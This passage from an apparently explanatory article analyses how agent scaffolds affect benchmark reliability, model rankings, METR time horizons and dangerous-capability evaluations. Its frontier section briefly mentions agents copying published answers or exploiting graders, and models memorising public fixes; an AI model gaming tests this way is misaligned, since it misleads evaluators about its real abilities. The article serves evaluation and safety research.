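| Design | Runs per model | Calculation | Reliability |
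|---|---|---|---|
| One scaffold, 50 tasks | 50 | 1 / (1 + 0.02 + 0.5 + 0.066) | 0.63 |
| One scaffold, 200 tasks | 200 | 1 / (1 + 0.005 + 0.5 + 0.016) | 0.66 |
| One scaffold, unlimited tasks | unlimited | 1 / (1 + 0.5) | 0.67 |
| Four scaffolds, the same 50 tasks with each | 200 | 1 / (1 + 0.02 + 0.125 + 0.016) | 0.86 |

With one scaffold, the model–scaffold term stays at 0.5 no matter how many tasks the models attempt. Spreading 200 runs over four scaffolds cuts it to 0.125, which helps far more than quadrupling the number of tasks. If the effects are normally distributed, as the method assumes, about 79% of model pairs appear in their true order at a reliability of 0.63, and about 88% do at 0.86.

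A leaderboard can also rank systems, and then a good match between a model and its scaffold is part of what the ranking should capture. The model–scaffold variance moves from the error to the quantity being measured. In the example, if the scaffolds have no other effects, 50 tasks rank systems with a reliability of

(1 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5 + (1 + 3.29)/50) = 0.95.

The same 50 runs per system would rank the underlying models with a reliability of only 0.63.

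### Reliability on nine benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues' main dataset contains 29,923 runs from the HAL leaderboard, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They count the same network at two reasoning-effort settings as two models. The table gives their median estimates and the number of model–scaffold pairs that HAL ran on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Pairs run, of those possible | Ranking systems | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
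|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 56 of 102 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 37 of 51 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 25 of 38 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 42 of 69 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 26 of 48 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO (contest programming) | 14 of 26 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
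| GAIA | 34 of 42 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 30 of 36 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online Mind2Web (web browsing) | 23 of 26 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

The benchmarks are more reliable for ranking systems (0.935 to 0.994) than for ranking models (0.148 to 0.841). Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise reliability by less than 0.1 on any benchmark.

The table describes rankings made with a single scaffold, because the variances that Hardy and colleagues publish reproduce the model figures only if n_S is 1. Using more scaffolds would help a lot. With GAIA's average variances, the formula gives about 0.34 for one scaffold and 0.67 for four.

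SciCode's high figure needs some caution because every model scored below 10% on the benchmark, and the log-odds scale magnifies differences between low scores. A model that solves 6% of the 65 tasks has about three times the odds of one that solves 2%, but it solves only two or three more tasks.

Hardy and colleagues also estimate how closely two scaffolds agree when they rank the same models on the same tasks. They call this inter-scaffold reliability:

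(σ²_M + σ²_TM/n_T) / (σ²_M + σ²_TM/n_T + σ²_MS + σ²_res/n_T).

The expected correlation between the models' results in the two scaffolds ranges from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. If the results are normally distributed, switching scaffolds would preserve the order of about 55% of model pairs on Online Mind2Web, close to the 50% expected by chance, and 82% on CORE-Bench Hard.

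The analysis also gives an 84% probability that scaffolds shift the chance of success on individual tasks more than models do, but it does not show whether scaffolds or models differ more in their average effect on a whole benchmark. A scaffold may therefore change which tasks get solved without raising the score. These shifts apply to all models in the same scaffold, so they do not affect comparisons between them.

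Some of the task-level shifts may come from faults, such as a browser that crashes on certain sites with one scaffold. The data also cover many models per scaffold but few scaffolds per model, and about a third of the task–model combinations have only one run. One run isn't enough to separate a model's particular difficulty with a task from bad luck.

### Estimates from two or three scaffolds

Each benchmark in the HAL data has only two or three scaffolds, usually a generalist and one or two built for the benchmark. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds ran on just one benchmark. The model–scaffold variance can only be estimated from models that ran with more than one scaffold, and some benchmarks have hardly any. Only one of the 13 models on USACO ran with both scaffolds, and only two of the 24 on SWE-bench Verified Mini did.

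Hardy and colleagues use Bayesian estimation, which starts from a broad assumption about the size of each variance and updates it with the data. With little data, the starting assumption has more influence and the intervals are wide. The 95% interval for inter-scaffold reliability runs from 0.004 to 0.577 on Online Mind2Web and from 0.631 to 0.947 on CORE-Bench Hard. Reliability probably differs between these two benchmarks, but the estimates for most of the others are imprecise. On several benchmarks, the interval for the model variance includes zero, so the data are consistent with no lasting differences between the models.

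The choice of scaffolds matters as well as their number. The method treats them as a random sample from a wider population, but one general-purpose scaffold and one specialist scaffold are not a random sample. The estimates therefore describe how rankings change between those two scaffolds, and two mature general-purpose scaffolds might rank models much more similarly.

Combining the benchmarks gives more overlap, because nine models ran on all nine benchmarks and HAL's generalist scaffold ran on eight of them. Hardy and colleagues project that a ranking of models across varied kinds of work would have a reliability of 0.75 if the tasks came from all nine benchmarks, compared with 0.44 if the same number came from one. This assumes that a single ranking across such different tasks is meaningful. Running about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for roughly $8,100, while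 running all the benchmarks in full costs more than $47,000.

On all four outside benchmarks used as a check, the combined ranking matched the models' order better than a plain average of HAL scores did. Three of those comparisons had only six or seven models, and chance could explain the advantage on any single benchmark.

### Stable rankings across 33 scaffolds

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) concludes that rankings stay stable when the scaffold changes, although absolute scores do not, which seems to contradict these results. The data cover eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 23 of the scaffolds, while the other seven benchmarks, all from HAL, have two each.

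One study tested whether a small set of tasks could replace a full benchmark. In its most relevant test, it left out all the systems that used one scaffold, chose a subset of tasks based on the other systems' results, and used that subset to predict how the omitted systems would do on the full benchmark. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the predicted and actual rankings had an average correlation of 0.92, and about 90% of pairs of systems were in the right order. The predictions explained only 65% of the variation in scores. On Online Mind2Web, they were less accurate than guessing the average score for every system, but the rank correlation stayed above 0.90.

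Part of his explanation is mathematical. Suppose the score on the full benchmark is roughly

α × (score on the subset) + β + a small error.

Any positive α and any β preserve the ranking if the error is small, but predicting the scores accurately requires the right values of both. For example, if three systems score 40%, 50% and 60% and the predictions are 20%, 25% and 30%, the predicted order is correct even though each prediction is half the actual score.

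Ndzomga offers two reasons why scaffold–model interaction might not change the ranking of models. First, a scaffold that lifts a weak model above a much stronger one on a hard benchmark may be difficult to build. Second, scaffolds tuned to one family of models may be a minority, so their effects are diluted among those of many others. He acknowledges that he can't tell from his data which reason is correct.

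However, his test keeps each system on its own scaffold, so it doesn't measure whether models keep their order when the scaffold changes. Each system's subset score also comes from the same runs as its full score. If a model does badly because its scaffold doesn't suit it, it scores low on both the subset and the full benchmark, and its rank still counts as correctly predicted. The result is closest to Hardy and colleagues' finding for systems, and agrees with it. It supports using fewer tasks to rank systems.

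### Rank changes when the scaffold changes

Gundlach and colleagues compare the same models across scaffolds, using HAL results for 18 models. On GAIA, switching from HAL's generalist scaffold to Hugging Face's Open Deep Research preserved the order of only about 58% of model pairs. On SciCode, the ranking stayed largely the same when the scaffold changed.

These results fit Hardy and colleagues' estimates well. Their average inter-scaffold reliability for GAIA is 0.333, which corresponds to about 61% of model pairs keeping their order. Both analyses use HAL data, so the match isn't independent confirmation. It does suggest that the reordering on GAIA is more than luck with individual tasks, because Hardy and colleagues' method accounts for such luck and their reliability estimate is still low.

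Hardy and colleagues find the highest agreement between scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard, but Gundlach and colleagues find a negative correlation there between the rankings in CORE-Agent and Claude Code. HAL's comparison of four Claude models shows how both results can hold. Four of the six pairs of models switch order between the two scaffolds, three of them because Opus 4.1 falls from first to last, perhaps by chance. Hardy and colleagues' figure covers three scaffolds and 34 models with a wide range of scores, so reordering a few similar models has little effect on it.

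Gundlach and colleagues distinguish scaffold changes that help every model from those that help some and hurt others, and they found the two kinds about equally common. ScienceAgentBench's own scaffold made every model in the comparison more accurate and cheaper than the generalist scaffold did. On GAIA, Open Deep Research raised some models' scores and lowered others'. A scaffold that helps every model can still change their ranking if it helps some more than others. This may be why Hardy and colleagues' reliability for ScienceAgentBench is only 0.628.

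In a separate analysis, Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolds explain more of the variation in price-performance than models do. A prediction of scores based only on the benchmark and the cost of the run accounted for about 52% of the variation. Adding which scaffold was used improved the prediction more than adding which model was used. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost.

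This doesn't mean scaffolds matter more than models for accuracy alone. Stronger models often cost more to run, so a prediction that includes cost already accounts for some of the difference between models. The result also doesn't directly show whether rankings change with the scaffold. A scaffold that made every model cheaper and better by the same amount would explain much of the variation without changing the models' order.

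### Why the studies disagree

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. In Hardy and colleagues' combined analysis, models account for about 3% of the variation in outcomes. Bulut attributes 88% of the variation in ability on Terminal-Bench 2.0 to models, 8% to scaffolds and 4% to particular model-scaffold pairs. The 3% is a share of the variation in single runs, most of which comes from chance and differences between tasks. Bulut excludes both and divides up only the variation between systems. A model effect that is hard to see in one run can therefore account for most of the difference between systems when results are averaged over a whole benchmark.

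A better comparison puts both studies' variances into the same formula. The table gives the highest reliability possible for each dataset with one scaffold and unlimited tasks. The HAL row combines Hardy and colleagues' estimates of general and benchmark-specific effects.

| Dataset | Model variance | Model–scaffold variance | Highest reliability with one scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAL, typical benchmark | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
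| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 2.40 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| SWE-bench Verified, where models and scaffolds overlap | 5.11 | 0.31 | 0.94 |

The comparison is rough because the two statistical models include different effects, but it suggests that HAL's models are closer together in performance than Terminal-Bench's and that their results depend more on the scaffold. HAL's figure would rise from 0.67 to 0.85 if it had Terminal-Bench's model variance, or to 0.90 if it had Terminal-Bench's model–scaffold variance instead.

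Any measure of this kind depends on how much the tested models differ. If the model variance in the invented example were 0.25 instead of 1, the reliability with one scaffold and 50 tasks would fall from 0.63 to 0.30, even with the same scaffolds and tasks. Liu and colleagues report a real example from SWE-bench Verified, using internal consistency, another measure of how well a test separates those who take it. It is 0.994 across all 134 submissions but only 0.475 among the top ten. A benchmark that reliably separates a 2023 model from a 2026 one may therefore not reliably rank the current leading models. HAL's range may also be narrower because it lists some models more than once, at different reasoning-effort settings.

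The higher model–scaffold variance on HAL may come from how people chose the pairs. HAL ran many models with a generalist scaffold that may have suited some of them poorly, which could help explain gaps of 34 points or more. On Terminal-Bench, teams mostly choose which pairs to submit, so poor matches are probably missing. HAL may therefore overstate how much the model ranking would change for someone choosing among several good scaffolds, and Terminal-Bench may understate it.

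Bulut's analysis of SWE-bench Verified shows how much sparse data can distort estimates of what models and scaffolds each contribute. Across all 166 runs, models account for 53% of the variation in ability and scaffolds for 38%. But 93 of the 111 models appear with only one scaffold, so it's unclear whether their high scores came from the model or the scaffold. Among the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlap, models account for 81% of the variation and scaffolds for 14%.

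The best direct evidence for stable rankings also comes from Bulut. He estimated the ability of 25 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 without using any runs in Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference scaffold, and compared the estimates with the models' results in Terminus 2. The rank correlation was 0.93. These models cover a wide range of ability, so the result is weaker evidence about the order of models with similar ability.

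*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) also finds that models matter more than scaffolds. Across a varied collection of benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst of eight models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst of four scaffolds. Having twice as many models as scaffolds inflates this ratio somewhat. More importantly, the analysis has no term for particular pairs of model and scaffold, so it treats each scaffold as helping every model equally and can't show whether the model ranking changes between scaffolds.

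To measure that properly, an evaluator needs to run the same models with several scaffolds. *Harness-Bench* (2026) does this in full, with ten models, seven scaffolds and 274 tasks. Bulut suggests that leaderboards could use fewer runs by testing every new model with one reference scaffold and a few strong models with every new scaffold.

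## Reading a capability frontier from scaffold-dependent scores

Even a ranking that stays the same under every scaffold doesn't show which tasks the leading model can do. The capability frontier is the boundary between the tasks the model can and cannot do, and anyone estimating it from test results has to treat successes and failures differently.

A valid success shows that a system can do a task, while a failure shows only that this system, under these limits, did not. Repeating the test says more about the system but not much more about the model. When a system fails all of n independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is

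1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is 31% after eight failures and 5% after 60. But if the scaffold's parser rejects every command, a model that could easily solve the task will also fail 60 times out of 60.

Successes need checking too, because an agent can copy a published answer or exploit the grader. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find such runs, according to its regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide the final scores.

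If the successes are valid and repeatable, the tasks that a model solves with the scaffolds tested are a subset of those it could solve with any permitted scaffold:

⋃ Solved(M, S, E; θ) over tested S ⊆ ⋃ Solved(M, S, E; θ) over permitted S.

Tests identify all the tasks within a model's capability only if the testers have found an adequate scaffold for each one. A frontier drawn from tests is therefore a lower bound, and how close it comes to the true frontier depends on how much effort the testers put into elicitation.

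### Time horizons as lower bounds

METR's time horizons are the best-known attempt to express a frontier as one number. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had skilled people attempt most of 170 tasks, which range from one-second choices to projects of many hours. They ran each model about eight times per task and fitted the curve

p = σ( β · (log h − log t) ),

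where t is the time a person needs, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. For OpenAI's o3, the current version of the paper gives about 110 minutes.

The appendix calls the results "a reasonable lower bound" because the team put limited effort into elicitation. Two models, o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each received two to three engineer-weeks of scaffold development. The others used the same scaffold with minor changes at most. More than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged, so there was room to spend more. But for most models, success levelled off well before the token limit, so a larger budget would probably have helped only with a scaffold that used it differently, for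 example by choosing the best of several attempts.

METR now tries scaffolds on a small development set before each model's main test. It later found that Claude Code and Codex did not clearly beat its own scaffolds, which suggests that its scores were a fairly tight lower bound on what the two models it checked could do.

A time horizon is a lower bound only with respect to elicitation. It also depends on estimates of how long humans take, and errors in those can make it too long or too short. METR thinks its estimates probably overstate how long an expert needs, which would make the horizons too long. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

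The estimates also become imprecise when a model solves nearly every task. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that, weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 received an estimate of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Better elicitation can't reveal much more on such a suite because few unsolved tasks remain.

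Even a precise horizon doesn't cleanly separate the tasks a model can do from those it can't. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who expects half of all attempts at any given two-hour task to succeed would therefore be wrong about most tasks.

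### How elicitation changes a forecast

A forecast that extrapolates from test scores also carries forward the elicitation behind them. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) makes this explicit by publishing two forecasts. The paper's own scaffold gave models a command line, Python and a file editor, and capped them at 50 messages. With that scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified, while the best public scaffold known to use the model reached 62.2%. Some of the 29-point gap may come from differences between the model's two versions.

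The researchers used release dates to predict how highly users would rate future models in head-to-head comparisons, then converted those ratings into benchmark scores. For January 2026, they forecast scores of 54% with light elicitation and 87% with strong elicitation.

The two paths were much closer together than forecast. Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, scored 76.8% with the minimal mini-SWE-agent, 23 points above the light forecast. Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had a published score of 80.8%, about six points below the strong forecast. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method left out recent advances in inference-time reasoning, which probably helped simple scaffolds most. mini-SWE-agent may also be better than the scaffold behind the light forecast, and some models may have memorised the public fixes.

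Some models still showed a gap. In their paper on harness disclosure, Zhang and colleagues cite differences between scaffolds of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on the same benchmark. A forecaster therefore can't add a constant 30 points to a minimal-scaffold score to estimate the score under strong elicitation.

A small gap can also mean that people have put little effort into scaffolds. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, the two forecasts for January 2026 were only 11 percentage points apart, at 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues attribute this to less work having been done on scaffolds for Cybench.

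### Papers that test one model and describe "AI"

Academic papers add a further delay, since the models they test may be well behind the frontier. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) defines the resulting "publication elicitation gap" as the difference between the systems a paper tested and the systems a reasonable reader would think it describes.

One study measured part of this gap with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150. Across 12,668 papers, the best model tested was a median of 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available at the time. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap grew by about four points a year.

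The gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, which most papers do not report. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those papers may come from more careful researchers, or the dates that Gringras and Salahshoor estimated for the others may be too late. Either way, the evidence that papers lag behind the frontier is stronger than the evidence that they lag by ten points.

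The audit also examined the full text of 4,766 papers. Only 18.4% stated when the tests took place, and among papers on reasoning models, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on. About half of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general. The claim "AI cannot do this" in such an abstract may rest on tests of an old model with reasoning off and no tools.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the experiments, so they can't say how many conclusions a newer model would overturn. They multiply the fractions of performance that remain after each weakness in a test, which leaves about 12% of frontier performance. This figure only illustrates the possible loss, because it treats the weaknesses as independent and the step labelled "scaffold" also changes the model.

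### Why the best of several scores is too high

More elicitation brings the measured frontier closer to the true one, but it also introduces an upward error. Suppose an evaluator tries five scaffolds, each with a true success rate of 60%, and runs each once on about 96 tasks, which gives each score a standard error of five points. The scores will differ by luck, and the evaluator will pick the highest.

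If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected best score is 60 + 5 × 1.163, or about 66%. The multiplier is the expected maximum of five draws from a standard normal distribution, and it increases with the number of scaffolds:

| Equally good scaffolds tried | Expected best score | Excess over the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 62.8% | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 65.8% | 5.8 points |
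| 10 | 67.7% | 7.7 points |
| 20 | 69.3% | 9.3 points |

The excess is smaller when all the scaffolds run on the same tasks, because an easy sample raises all their scores together. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the expected best of five falls from 65.8% to 64.1%.

An evaluator can remove the bias by choosing the scaffold on a development set and then scoring only the winner on held-out tasks. In the example, the winner scores about 66% on the development set and, on average, 60% on the held-out tasks. METR likewise picks a scaffold on its development tasks and then tests it on a separate, larger set.

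If the development and held-out sets contain tasks of similar difficulty, the winning scaffold's two scores give a range for the true success rate of the best scaffold tried. Its development score is, on average, at least as high as that rate. Its held-out score is, on average, no higher than that rate, because the evaluator may not have picked the best scaffold.

Rerunning the winning scaffold on the development tasks removes the luck of individual runs, but the scaffold may also contain advice that happens to suit those tasks, and only new tasks can expose that. The held-out set also loses its value if the evaluator revises the scaffold after seeing the result and tests again, and after several rounds it becomes another development set.

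### Scaffolds found by automated search

Automated search makes the selection problem more serious because software can propose and test many more scaffolds than a person can. Zhang and colleagues report that Agentic Harness Engineering raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%, but Barbaste and colleagues give the system's final score as 71.9%. Another system, Meta-Harness, searches over the scaffold's code and reached 76.4% with a fixed model. That figure comes without a starting score, so the size of any gain is unknown.

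A rise of 7.3 points equals between six and seven of the benchmark's 89 tasks. If each candidate's score had a run-to-run error of three points, the highest-scoring of ten equally good candidates would appear 4.6 points better than it was. Selection could therefore explain much of such a gain if the reported result was the highest score from the search, without a fresh test. Selection could also favour scaffolds that work around faulty tasks, since an audit found defects in 28 of the 89.

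Zhang and colleagues mention that the scaffolds from Agentic Harness Engineering transfer between model families. This makes it less likely that the search only exploited behavior specific to GPT-5.4. The transfer doesn't settle whether the gain carries over to new tasks, because two models can benefit from the same advice about the same 89 problems. To find out, an evaluator would freeze the scaffold after the search and compare it with the original on tasks from outside the benchmark.

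Some scaffold gains probably transfer to new tasks. The Duke scaffold for ARC-AGI-3 worked on a game its builders had not seen, and methods developed on the public games did well on hidden ones. General improvements, such as preserving history or checking work, should transfer better than instructions tied to one set of tasks. Automated searches will differ in how much of their gain is general, so each needs its own held-out test.

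People can find large gains without a search. Zhang and colleagues also list changes to prompts, supporting software and checks that raised a fixed model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5%. That gain is almost twice the one from Agentic Harness Engineering, though the starting score was much lower.

### Matching the score to the question

Zhang and colleagues point out that people read the same score as a property of a model, as a measure of the field's progress and as a property of an agent they might deploy. They argue that only the last reading is well defined without further work. A fourth use is to decide whether a model lacks a dangerous ability. Each use calls for a different score:

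| Question | Most useful score | Main error to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Which product should an organisation choose? | Each finished product's score on new samples of the organisation's own tasks, with cost | Expecting the winner to repeat the score that won |
| Which model is better? | Scores from several scaffolds, with equal elicitation effort for each model | Crediting the model with its scaffold's contribution |
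| How fast is the frontier moving? | Repeated measurements on comparable tasks with comparable elicitation | Mistaking better elicitation for better models |
| Is a dangerous ability absent? | The best result after strong elicitation, plus a safety margin | Treating one scaffold's failure as proof |

A buyer can ignore what a model might do in a scaffold that is not for sale. Reliability matters more to a buyer. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks a model completes 80% of the time are a sixth to a quarter as long as those it completes half the time. Higher accuracy does not have to cost more. In Starace's GAIA experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro with the planner-then-executor scaffold was the cheapest combination at both levels of difficulty and the most accurate at the harder level.

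Comparing models is harder because a single shared scaffold may suit one of them better, and Hardy and colleagues found that rankings from one scaffold are often unreliable. Each model can instead use its best scaffold, but then the number of scaffolds tried has to be the same for each. By the table above, a developer that tries 20 scaffolds would report a score 6.5 points higher, on average, than a rival that tries two, even if both models and all the scaffolds were equally good. Scoring each model's chosen scaffold on held-out tasks removes this advantage.

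Suppose the measured horizon is the true horizon multiplied by g, the share that elicitation brings out. If g is the same for every model, the measured doubling time is correct even though every horizon is too short. If g changes over time, the measured doubling time is distorted. For example, if the true horizon doubles every seven months and g rises from one half to one over two years, the measurements contain one extra doubling, and the doubling time appears to be 5.4 months.

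ErnestScribbler's reanalysis also shows that errors in human times affect the horizons more than their doubling time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

According to *METR Time Horizons*, horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. To produce that acceleration alone, better elicitation would have to multiply measured horizons by a further factor of 3.3 every year. It could do so briefly, but because g can't rise above one, elicitation is unlikely to explain a trend that lasts several years.

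Evaluators need to do the most elicitation when they want to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Many developers have committed to choosing their safeguards based on measured capabilities. Suppose one of them had set a threshold at 50% on SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have seemed safely below it, scoring 33% with the simple scaffold of Pimpale and colleagues, even though the model had already scored above 60% with a public scaffold.

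In this setting, the evaluator should count every task solved with any scaffold and use a low θ, since an attack that works one time in ten may be enough to cause harm. The upward bias from picking the best result matters less here because it errs on the side of caution. A better scaffold that nobody has tried remains a risk. A safety margin can allow for it, and experience with earlier models gives some idea of how large to make it, but what happened to the 2025 forecasts shows that the margin can't be a fixed number of points. The evaluator should also repeat the test when better scaffolds appear, even if the model has not changed.

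### One frontier or a profile

Scores would be easier to interpret if each model had one position on a single frontier. Tasks would then have roughly the same order of difficulty for every model, and a result on one benchmark would predict results on the others.

Good evidence supports a common factor of this kind. Pimpale and colleagues cite a finding that a single weighted combination of benchmark scores accounts for about 80% of the variation between models. When they used this combination to predict scores on a benchmark it had not included, the typical error was 6.8 points, compared with 14.6 for predictions from release dates. ECI rests on the same idea. Kwa and colleagues also found that different models tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.73, though very short tasks that nearly every recent model solves probably inflate that figure.

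In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tested whether static questions can predict how well a model will do as an agent. They took 14 models with known scores on four agent benchmarks, including GAIA and SWE-bench Verified, and searched 19 static benchmarks for the questions whose results best tracked those scores. A regression then turned a new model's answers into a predicted agent score. When they left out each model in turn and predicted its score from the others, the average error was below four points, and about 85% of model pairs were ranked correctly. Running the questions cost less than 1% as much as a full agent test.

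The models took no actions in the test, so this accuracy suggests that much of what makes a good agent already shows in single answers. It is weaker evidence for a single frontier, because the method chooses different questions and weights for each agent benchmark, which would be unnecessary if one general ability explained performance on all of them. The method also predicts only one score per model, so it can't show how that score would change with another scaffold. An error of four points is small across a wide range of models but too large to separate the leaders when they are less than five points apart, as they were on SWE-bench Pro.

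The same reservation applies to the 80%, because including a wide range of models makes a common factor look stronger. Among the best current models, the remaining 20% may determine which one suits a particular job.

Differences between kinds of work are much larger. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for 16 features of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or a changing environment. Relative to what a task's length would predict, success rates were about eight percentage points lower with each additional feature. None of their tasks had more than eight of these features, while writing a good research paper would have at least nine. But success rates improved at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks, as we would expect if a common factor affected both.

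METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but that models remained weaker on tasks that require judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. An average over both kinds of task would hide the models' weakness at judgement.

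*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from ECI with those that OpenAI and Google observed in their internal work. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the observed ones. Part of this gap may come from whose working time is used to measure the tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a repository's maintainers to fix the same issues, and METR's horizons are mostly in contractors' time. If the companies measured tasks by how long their experienced staff would need, that could reduce the 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. The rest could arise because the companies' internal work is messier, which would be a real difference in what the models can do.

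A single index also needs a scale on which equal gains represent equal improvements in capability. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure has one. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found this problem in METR's data, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Increasing a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

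An index is still useful for coarse comparisons, such as showing that a paper tested a model well behind the frontier, or choosing which of 50 models to put through an expensive agent test. For the models chosen, a profile is more informative. It would list the success rate for each type of task, along with the cost per success, with a minimal scaffold and with the best one found. The best scaffold would be scored on held-out tasks. GPT-6 Astra's entry for ARC-AGI-3 would show both 62.7% and 99.9%, each beside the scaffold that produced it.
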